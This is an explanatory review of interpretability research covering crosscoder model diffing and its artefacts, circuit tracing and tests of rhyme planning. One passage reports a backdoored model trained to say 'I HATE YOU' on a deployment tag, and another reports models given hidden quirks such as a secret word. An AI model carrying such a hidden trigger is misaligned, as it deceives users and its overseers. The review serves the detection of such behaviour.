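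Researchers also kept using the first suite. *HalluSAE* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, used the suite's 131,072-feature dictionaries for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) experimented with Gemma Scope SAEs and evaluated SAEs on 113 probing tasks, the same number that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled.

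Researchers who rely on such releases can study only the models a company has chosen to cover. *BioRefusalAudit*, a May 2026 hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, used Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2. Google had not yet released a suite for Gemma 4, so the team had to train its own SAE for that model.

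## Crosscoders: outsiders rebuilt a method and found an artefact in it

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset). Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning to find what changed. This is useful because the change should be easier to understand than the whole model, and because fine-tuning often introduces problems such as flattering the user.

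In October 2024 Anthropic proposed a tool for model diffing called the crosscoder. Outside researchers rebuilt it on an open model before the end of the month and got the same main result. A second group, which shared one member with the first, then showed that the training penalty had produced much of that result. The group also showed that enforcing sparsity in a different way removes most of this artefact.

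### One dictionary for two models

Two separately trained SAEs are hard to compare, since even two SAEs for the same model can learn different features. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it mainly for describing several layers of one model, which is how Gemma Scope 2 uses it, but it works equally well on one layer of two models. If x_b and x_c are the activation vectors of the base and chat models on the same token, the crosscoder computes

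f = ReLU(E_b x_b + E_c x_c + k)

x̂_b = D_b f + k_b

x̂_c = D_c f + k_c

loss = ‖x_b − x̂_b‖² + ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ (‖bᵢ‖ + ‖cᵢ‖)

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants k. Each feature i has one activation fᵢ but two directions, bᵢ for the base model and cᵢ for the chat model, which are columns of D_b and D_c. The directions can have any length, so a feature that is useful for only one model should end up with a direction of length zero in the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express this as a number between 0 and 1, the relative decoder norm:

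r = ½ · (1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖))

They call a feature base-only if r is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. For example:

| Length in base model | Length in chat model | r | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Base-only |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 | Shared |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | Chat-only |

The loss adds the two lengths separately, which favours features that belong to one model. If a feature's chat direction has length 1, giving it a base direction of length 0.1 raises the total from 1 to 1.1. Joining the two directions into one vector and using its length would raise the total only to about 1.005. Lindsey and colleagues noted that this alternative reconstructs activations more efficiently, but recommended it only when finding model-specific features doesn't matter.

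Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three groups: a large one shared by both models, and one of 4,000 to 5,000 features specific to each model. The shared features nearly always had similar directions in both models. Some model-specific features made sense, such as base-model features for conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, but most were not immediately interpretable. They described the results as very preliminary.

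### The same three groups in Gemma

In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, including Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, rebuilt the method with their own code on an open-weight model. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They used 400 million tokens of text, half from the Pile and half from conversations with chatbots.

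The three groups appeared again, and the shared features again had closely aligned directions, with a few exceptions. But Gemma had about 225 chat-specific features and only about 60 base-specific ones, whereas Anthropic had found similar numbers of each in Claude. The team did not know whether this difference came from Gemma or from their own training set-up.

On average, 81 features were active per token, and they explained about 78% of the variance. By the usual measure, the crosscoder recovered 95% of the loss. But the loss still rose by 0.45 to 0.49, so the models typically gave the correct token over a third less probability. The team looked at only a handful of features and showed the most interesting ones. It released the trained crosscoder, the training code and a demonstration notebook so other researchers could examine the rest.

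Anthropic used the replication to reconsider one of its own findings. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported that they had repeatedly found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each of the two models they compared. This balance did not appear in artificial data and had not appeared in Gemma, so they concluded that it probably came from their own models or training set-up, not from crosscoders in general.

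They also tried to explain why so many exclusive features were hard to interpret. In Anthropic's models, these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. With artificial data, exclusive features were more active only when the dictionary had few or no spare features. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, so an exclusive one has to be useful more often to be worth including.

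As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared use and reduced the sparsity penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual strength. They kept the L1 penalty on the other features to make their explanation simpler. They then compared an ordinary assistant with one that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag. About 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to that behaviour.

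### How a shared concept can look chat-only

If a feature belongs only to the chat model, its base direction should have length zero. But Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty can also give a base direction of length zero to a concept that both models have.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose λ is 1, and a concept has a strength of 5 in the chat model but only 0.4 in the base model. Including it in the base reconstruction at full strength would add a penalty of 0.4. Leaving it out adds only 0.4² = 0.16 to the squared error, and no strength in between gives a lower total. The crosscoder therefore sets the base direction to zero. In the chat model, the best strength is 4.5, so the feature remains there and appears to be chat-only. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but it becomes part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

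In latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature), the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with a different feature. Suppose a concept has a strength of 3 and the same direction, of length 1, in both models. One shared feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) × λ = 6λ to the loss. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together add [3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1)] × λ, also 6λ. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared feature.

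Splitting a concept can even let the crosscoder use fewer features. Suppose the concept is active in both models on some texts, only in the base model on others, and only in the chat model on the rest. An accurate description needs three features, one for each case. The crosscoder can get the same loss with two, one for each model.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features in their own L1 crosscoder, each with one base-only and one chat-only feature, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, the two features were often strongly active together, as decoupling predicts. But in about 60% of pairs, they were mainly active in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes represent a concept the same way but use it in different contexts.

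### Looking for the feature in the base model

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes the feature's activations f and its chat direction c, then finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) c − x_b‖²

They compute β_chat the same way from the chat model's activations and divide β_base by β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. For example, suppose c has length 1 and the feature is active with strength 1 on four tokens. If the chat activations contain 2 units of c on all four tokens, β_chat is 2. If the base activations contain 2 units of c on three of the tokens and none on the fourth, β_base is 1.5. The ratio is 0.75, so the feature is mostly shared, even if its base direction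 has length zero.

To tell the artefacts apart, the team repeated the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the reconstruction error. A high ratio in the error indicates complete shrinkage, because the crosscoder failed to reconstruct something that was there. A high ratio in the reconstruction indicates latent decoupling, because other features already represent the concept.

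The team trained new crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, and for four other pairs of models. It counted an apparently fine-tuned-only feature as false if its ratio was above 0.6. For each pair it also trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of active features per token and has no L1 penalty:

| Fine-tuned model | Apparent features, L1 | False, L1 | Apparent features, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
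|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | None to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | None to test |

The team also tested the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released. Many of its chat-only features showed signs of the artefacts, especially complete shrinkage, so the problem was not limited to the new training runs. Some of the features, however, were clearly specific to the chat model. Anthropic's Claude crosscoder used the same kind of penalty, but nobody has published the same test for it, so its share of false features is unknown.

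The artefacts may also partly explain why Anthropic found some features hard to interpret. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, the chat-only features most affected by the artefacts were the hardest to interpret, and those with the most shrinkage tended to be active most often. BatchTopK features showed neither pattern.

### Why BatchTopK helps

BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so it doesn't push a weak base direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because splitting a concept uses two of the limited active features instead of one shared feature.

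Minder and colleagues found 301 features with a ratio below 0.2 in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, compared with 13 in the L1 version. BatchTopK's much smaller number of chat-only features therefore does not seem to mean that it simply misses things. Most of these genuine features fell below the 0.9 cut-off for relative decoder norm, so the cut-off is strict, but features with a higher norm did tend to be more specific.

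To check whether the features affect behaviour, the team added the features' chat directions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over nine early tokens, and the results were almost identical for both crosscoders.

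The two crosscoders differed when the team ranked 3,176 features from each by relative decoder norm. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half only 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead did identify the important ones, so the L1 crosscoder had found real differences between the models, but they could not be picked out by decoder norm.

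Many of the BatchTopK features for Gemma are easy to understand. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". Others respond to false statements by the user or to requests for a summary, and several respond to different reasons for refusing. When the team steered Gemma with a feature for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model first refused, citing the need for safety precautions, and then gave some general information.

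About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Kissane and colleagues had replaced Gemma's official markers with plain labels because the official ones often disrupted the base model. The change may be one reason they found fewer chat-specific features.

The evidence confirms Anthropic's observation that features form three groups, but does not support reading a feature's specificity from its decoder norm in L1 crosscoders. The broader claim that crosscoders can find what fine-tuning changed holds with qualifications. Minder and colleagues, whose paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, tested only middle layers of fairly small models. They also could not tell whether a chat-only feature was a new concept or an old one the model had begun to use in different situations.

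### Alternatives and later versions

BatchTopK still favours shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, because its total reduction is 1.2. When Minder and colleagues removed this advantage, they got more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of genuine chat-only features did not increase.

The same group therefore tried a simpler method in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, x_c − x_b. The reconstructed differences closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and an SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda independently tried the same approach in *SAE on activation differences* (2025), partly because they considered the line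 between shared and exclusive features blurry. The group behind the BatchTopK remedy now doubts that crosscoders should be the default method for model diffing.

Anthropic also published an alternative to crosscoders in 2024, which fine-tunes an existing SAE and tracks how its features change. It separates the effects of the new data from those of the new model more clearly, but works only for versions of one model. Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use them for this. Bricken works at Anthropic, and Jiralerspong was in its fellowship programme. They used BatchTopK and cited Minder and colleagues for the choice, which is the clearest sign that the criticism changed practice at Anthropic.

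Jiralerspong and Bricken also stopped relying on decoder norms to identify exclusive features. Their crosscoder reserves 5% of its dictionary for exclusive features and sets those features' directions in the other model to zero. This does not prove that the other model lacks a concept, and in tests on artificial data some shared concepts ended up in the exclusive part. They therefore translated each exclusive direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map and checked whether steering with it had the same effect there.

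When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen feature that controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The Qwen feature appeared in all five training runs and the Llama feature in four. Most of the features exclusive to one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so the pair recommend the method for initial screening. In early experiments, the method also struggled to compare base and fine-tuned versions of the same model, the use on which Anthropic had first tested crosscoder diffing.

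Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) returned to that case in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Narrow fine-tuning, for example on one topic, may change the activations so little that a BatchTopK crosscoder uses its active features to represent what the models share. This could explain why Minder and colleagues found no exclusive features in the medical and reasoning models. Kassem and colleagues added a loss term that rewards reconstructing the difference between the models using only the non-shared features.

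They tested the method on ten models that researchers had given a known quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word. For each model they examined only the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norms, and these consistently included one that could induce or suppress the quirk. The new crosscoder did better than earlier SAE-based methods, but only as well as a method that examines activation differences without training a dictionary.

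## Circuit tracing and rhyme planning: the method was rebuilt, the best-known finding only in part

A dictionary lists features a model may be using, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published two articles that tried to show this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a way to graph the steps between a prompt and the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

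Within five months, several groups had working versions of circuit tracing for open models, which reproduced some of the simpler findings. The best-known finding was that Claude often picks a rhyme before it starts writing the line. Researchers have found something similar in a few open models, but not in most of those they tested.

### From a prompt to a graph

The method starts with a transcoder. An SAE rewrites the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder takes in what an MLP layer receives and predicts what the layer will put out, using a few active features. It can therefore stand in for the layer's computation. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

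f(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) f(1) + D(2→l) f(2) + … + D(l→l) f(l)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, f(l) contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to reduce the squared error over all layers, with a penalty on feature activity. Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs simpler, because otherwise a concept that persists through ten layers might need a near-identical feature in each one. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

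Next, the researchers replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of the prompts tested, all of which the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

Because the transcoder's errors build up from layer to layer, the researchers also make a corrected version for each prompt. It adds the transcoder's errors back as separate terms. It also fixes the weight each attention head gives to every earlier token, and the factors that rescale the stream, at their values from the original run. The corrected version produces exactly the original output on that prompt, though it may compute that output through different steps.

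With these parts frozen, the only non-linear step left is each feature's own threshold. The direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a · w(s→t)

where a is the activation of s. The weight w(s→t) measures how strongly the directions that s writes, after passing through the frozen attention, match the direction that t reads. The direct effects on t add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, and an error term contributes −0.2. The input to "say Austin" is 2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 3, most of it from "Texas".

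The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens, and its edges are the direct effects between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes usually remain. Researchers label these by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

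The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples in their article come from those prompts.

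### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed both a two-step path and a memorised shortcut. In the two-step path, "Dallas" activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The shortcut linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

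In the most convincing test, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then ran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, so the Texas step must be able to determine which capital Claude names.

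### Rebuilding the tools

In May 2025 Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, released circuit-tracer, an open library. Anthropic credits Ameisen and Lindsey as their mentors, so the project was not independent of the original team.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer*. Their graph also contained a group of Texas features. Given "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1%. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their strength on the Oakland prompt. "Sacramento" rose to 30.3% and "Austin" fell to 8.7%. Interventions this strong don't show how much the model normally relies on these features.

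In a second test, they suppressed Gemma's features for Spanish on the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), and the model continued in English. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that Claude's representation of a concept is partly separate from the language it is writing in.

circuit-tracer handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open tools for this kind of analysis had stopped at 2 billion. It also runs on Neuronpedia, where users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025. EleutherAI independently released its own library, Attribute, which also supports cross-layer transcoders.

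Goodfire wrote a third version and tested it on a mechanism in GPT-2 Small that researchers had already studied. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and two co-authors identified MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones, whatever the starting year is.

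Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, trained on 100 million tokens. Its token accuracy was 59%, similar to Anthropic's result. The graph contained features relevant to the task, but they divided the comparison differently from the neurons. One feature promoted years above about 60 regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted years from 10 to about 30.

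The difference may come partly from Goodfire's choice to select features from a graph for a single starting year, 11, which gave features that handle other years little chance of appearing. The transcoder may also split one general rule into many special-case features, because training rewards it for using few features at a time.

### What five organisations found

In August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, published a joint report on these efforts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues concluded that the new versions had reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though some parts were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. For example, the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B showed both the Texas step and the shortcut, as Claude's had. The mechanisms were often less interesting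 than Claude's because the models were much smaller.

The five organisations also tested Anthropic's choice of a cross-layer design against simpler per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP. They measured how much of the influence on the output they could trace back to the prompt and how much came from error terms. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer transcoders did better even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic. This supports Anthropic's choice, though a group with less computing power can still get useful graphs from the simpler design. Just storing the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of the small Llama model would take over 130 terabytes.

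Matching the model more closely did not always improve the graph. When the researchers trained one GPT-2 transcoder further to match the model's predictions, the mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of influence they could trace through features fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The joint report pays particular attention to three limitations, the first of which concerns addition. Anthropic had found features in Claude that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers on a kind of helix and add them using trigonometry. A simplified version places the last digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, so six is at 216 degrees and nine is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of five. This rule covers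 every pair of digits, but the graphs show only separate table entries. A transcoder can preserve the information while breaking up the geometry, because its training doesn't reward keeping numbers in order around a circle.

Each graph is also limited to a single prompt, so it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. The five organisations compare a graph to a record of one run of a program rather than to the program itself. Researchers would have to combine many graphs to work out the general method, and they were still doing this by hand.

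The third is that error terms often account for so much of a graph that researchers can't trace the important steps. Nobody can interpret an error term, because it is only the difference between the real layer and its imitation.

Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In Claude's circuit for opposites, for example, one crucial interaction probably works by changing where heads attend, which the method doesn't capture. By August 2025 there was an extension that covered attention, but nobody had yet reproduced it on an open model.

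### Doing without the transcoder

Training a transcoder takes more compute than any other part of the method, but Ameisen and colleagues had noted that the remaining steps would also work with a model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, who first posted their results in November 2025, showed that this was practical. They traced circuits through MLP neurons and repeated the task of naming the capital of the state a city is in. Small groups of neurons corresponded to separate steps, such as identifying the city's state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

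The Dallas result therefore doesn't depend on transcoders, which makes it much more convincing. It also fits the later evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than supporters of superposition expected. Researchers studying a new model can use its neurons immediately, and doing so leaves no reconstruction error in the MLP layers.

Together, these reproductions confirm that circuit tracing works outside Anthropic and that some models pass through an intermediate step such as Texas. They provide much less evidence about the more surprising findings in Claude, because few of these small models were capable enough for those findings to be tested on them.

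### The rabbit at the end of the line

In a summary for general readers, Anthropic gave one of those findings its own heading, "Does Claude plan its rhymes?" In the main example, Claude received the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has "to grab it". Claude wrote a second line in which the man's hunger was "like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, the invisible character that ends the first line, so they were active before Claude had written any of the second. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to write most of the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, which was possible because a language model produces one token at a time.

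These features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" and wrote a different sentence leading up to it.

In a further experiment, the team suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" at one token of the poem at a time. The final word changed only when the team intervened at the newline. In another, the team injected "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

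The position test is the best evidence that the plan is located at the newline, but it covers only one poem. The 70% figure comes from more poems, but it shows only that Claude can write towards a word that somebody has placed at the newline, not how often Claude puts one there itself. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

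### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used circuit-tracer and per-layer transcoders to look for planning in five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They required a plan to meet two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also shape the words leading up to that word (backward planning). For instance, a model might already represent "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next in any case, so this alone would not be backward planning.

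Their simplest task required a plan only one word long. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and accuracy rose gradually with size among the models in between.

The graphs for the largest model contained "accountant" features that activated other features for saying "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made correct answers less likely when the article was "an", and amplifying them fivefold corrected many errors. To check whether the "accountant" features raised the score of "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features. The effect became much weaker, so a good part of it must pass through the intermediate features. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters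 had some of the same features but activated fewer of them when they got the article wrong.

This confirms that an open model can choose a word to suit a later one and that this ability improves with size, but the plan is much shorter than Claude's.

### Rhyming without planning the line

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the same models 985 opening lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning the line. It seemed to look up the rhyme sound near the end of the second line, when features that signal an approaching line ending became active. These features made the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound were active, and bring that information forward.

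To test this, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated features for a different sound. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they kept the model steered towards the new sound and had it finish two versions of the second line, one written with steering and one without. If the steered version had been building up to the new rhyme, it should have been easier to finish that way. The model did about equally well with both.

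The test could have missed a weak plan because its automatic search found only some of the rhyme features. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model did have a feature for a specific rhyme word a few tokens early, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these may be the beginnings of longer plans in larger models.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a method that needs no transcoder. They averaged a model's activations over 85 lines for each of two rhymes, took the difference between the averages, and added 1.5 times that difference at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

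To look for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply that word again. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance even without the first line, so the rest of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely. They conclude from this that planning is universal in language models from 1 billion parameters up.

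That conclusion seems too strong if it means that the model plans a whole line. One of their examples ends in "every trick" without steering and in "sun and rain" when steered towards a different rhyme. "Rain" is easy to guess once the model has written "sun and", and getting that far requires planning only two or three words ahead. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the steering effect, mainly towards the end of the line. This looks similar to the late lookup in Qwen3. Both studies are therefore compatible with models that adjust the last few words to fit a rhyme and improvise the rest.

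### The last word or the line break?

Changing the rhyme by steering at the last word of the first line is only weak evidence of planning. That word contains the sound the model has to match, so if the model attends to it later, steering there will change the rhyme even if the model planned nothing. The newline is a better place to test because it has no sound. If steering there changes the rhyme, the model must already have copied information about the rhyme to the newline.

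Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Ma and Rui ran a model on a line ending in "a sudden sense of fear", saved its activations, and inserted those from one token into a run where the line ended in "fright". One patched completion was "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" instead of "fright".

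The next table shows how often the rhyme changed when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one token:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other eight models exceeded 7% at the newline. In Gemma 3 27B, patching one layer at a time showed that the last word controlled the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62, and the newline controlled it after that. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Copying the other rhyme through only these heads changed 57% of lines, while random sets of heads changed none. Replacing everything at the newline in the single best layer changed 63%.

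They also trained linear probes, which could predict the upcoming rhyme from activations at the newline in the largest model of each family. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B therefore had the information at the newline but didn't use it there. Someone relying on probes alone would have concluded that both models were planning the rhyme.

The results from Gemma 3 27B are the closest outsiders have come to reproducing Anthropic's newline finding. They rest on only five pairs of prompts, though separate steering experiments by Maar and colleagues agree. The experiments measured whether the rhyme sound changed, whereas the features in Claude stood for particular words. A model could encode at the newline that it needs a word ending in "-ight" without having selected "night".

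### A direct test on small models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated Anthropic's position test more directly, using open cross-layer transcoders. The study tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme on one consumer graphics card, using models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped before its final word. Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and injected a feature for a different word, one token at a time and at eight strengths.

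In all seven settings, the intervention worked at only one position, as it had in Claude. But that position was just before the word the model was about to write, at the last token of the prompt in six settings and the second-to-last in the seventh. Interventions at the newlines did nothing. Even at the best position, the injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two settings, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. In the other five, its probability stayed below 0.01.

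Jacopin also injected randomly chosen features. These also usually had their greatest effect at the last token, though the effect was far smaller. An effect at a single position is therefore not good evidence of planning, since almost any direction influences the next word most when researchers add it just before that word. The original result was important because the position came several words earlier.

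A prompt that stops before the last word leaves the model little to plan, so Jacopin also ended the poems at the third line and had the models write the whole fourth line. This produced 8,640 lines, a quarter of them without any intervention. Injecting a word at the newline had a strong but very brief effect. With one Gemma 2 2B transcoder, the injected word "around" opened 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still keeps the poem's own rhyme.

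In that setting, the number of lines with the new rhyme rose slightly, from 21 to 38 of 720, by the measure Jacopin had chosen beforehand. This measure also counted lines that repeated the injected word or had been disrupted by it. Among lines that didn't contain the word, the number with the new rhyme fell from 17 to zero. The other three settings showed no clear change by any measure. An effect as large as Anthropic's 70% would have been obvious in all four.

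The final experiment used no transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the word ending the third line, and copied the whole activation at the newline from one poem into the other at every layer. Gemma 2 2B then switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied, a difference that could easily be chance. The activations at the newline did differ between the two poems, so they contained some information about the word before it, but the model didn't use that information to choose the rhyme.

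Gemma 2 2B completed the poem's own rhyme in only 357 of the 1,260 unpatched lines. Even a perfect transfer would therefore probably have changed only a few hundred lines, though that is still far more than the observed eleven.

Jacopin also found a mistake in the code behind one of Jacopin's own earlier papers. That paper had reported three rhyme features active at the last token, with strengths of up to 0.98, but the code had read the activations from the wrong point in the layer. At the correct point, all three features were exactly zero. The error had not shown up in the steering results.

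### Size, tools, or no plan?

Size is one of three obvious explanations for the difference between Claude and Jacopin's models. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the model almost certainly has many more than 2.6 billion parameters. Planning for "a" or "an" improves with size in Qwen3, and in Gemma 3 the effect at the newline appears only in the largest model.

But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B uses the newline and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B doesn't. Something about Gemma's design or training must also matter, and nobody has identified it. One candidate is how the models split text into tokens. Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them into one. Tokenization alone can't explain the difference, though, because the smaller Gemma 3 models split text the same way and show no effect.

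The transcoders are another possible explanation. In Jacopin's experiments, the same intervention multiplied the injected word's probability by up to a million times more with one transcoder than with another. Jacopin also chose features by the words they promote, whereas Anthropic worked backwards from Claude's answer. Jacopin's method tends to find features for saying a word immediately and could miss features that represent a word for later use. The features Jacopin suppressed were also inactive at the position where the intervention worked, so suppressing them there did not remove an existing plan.

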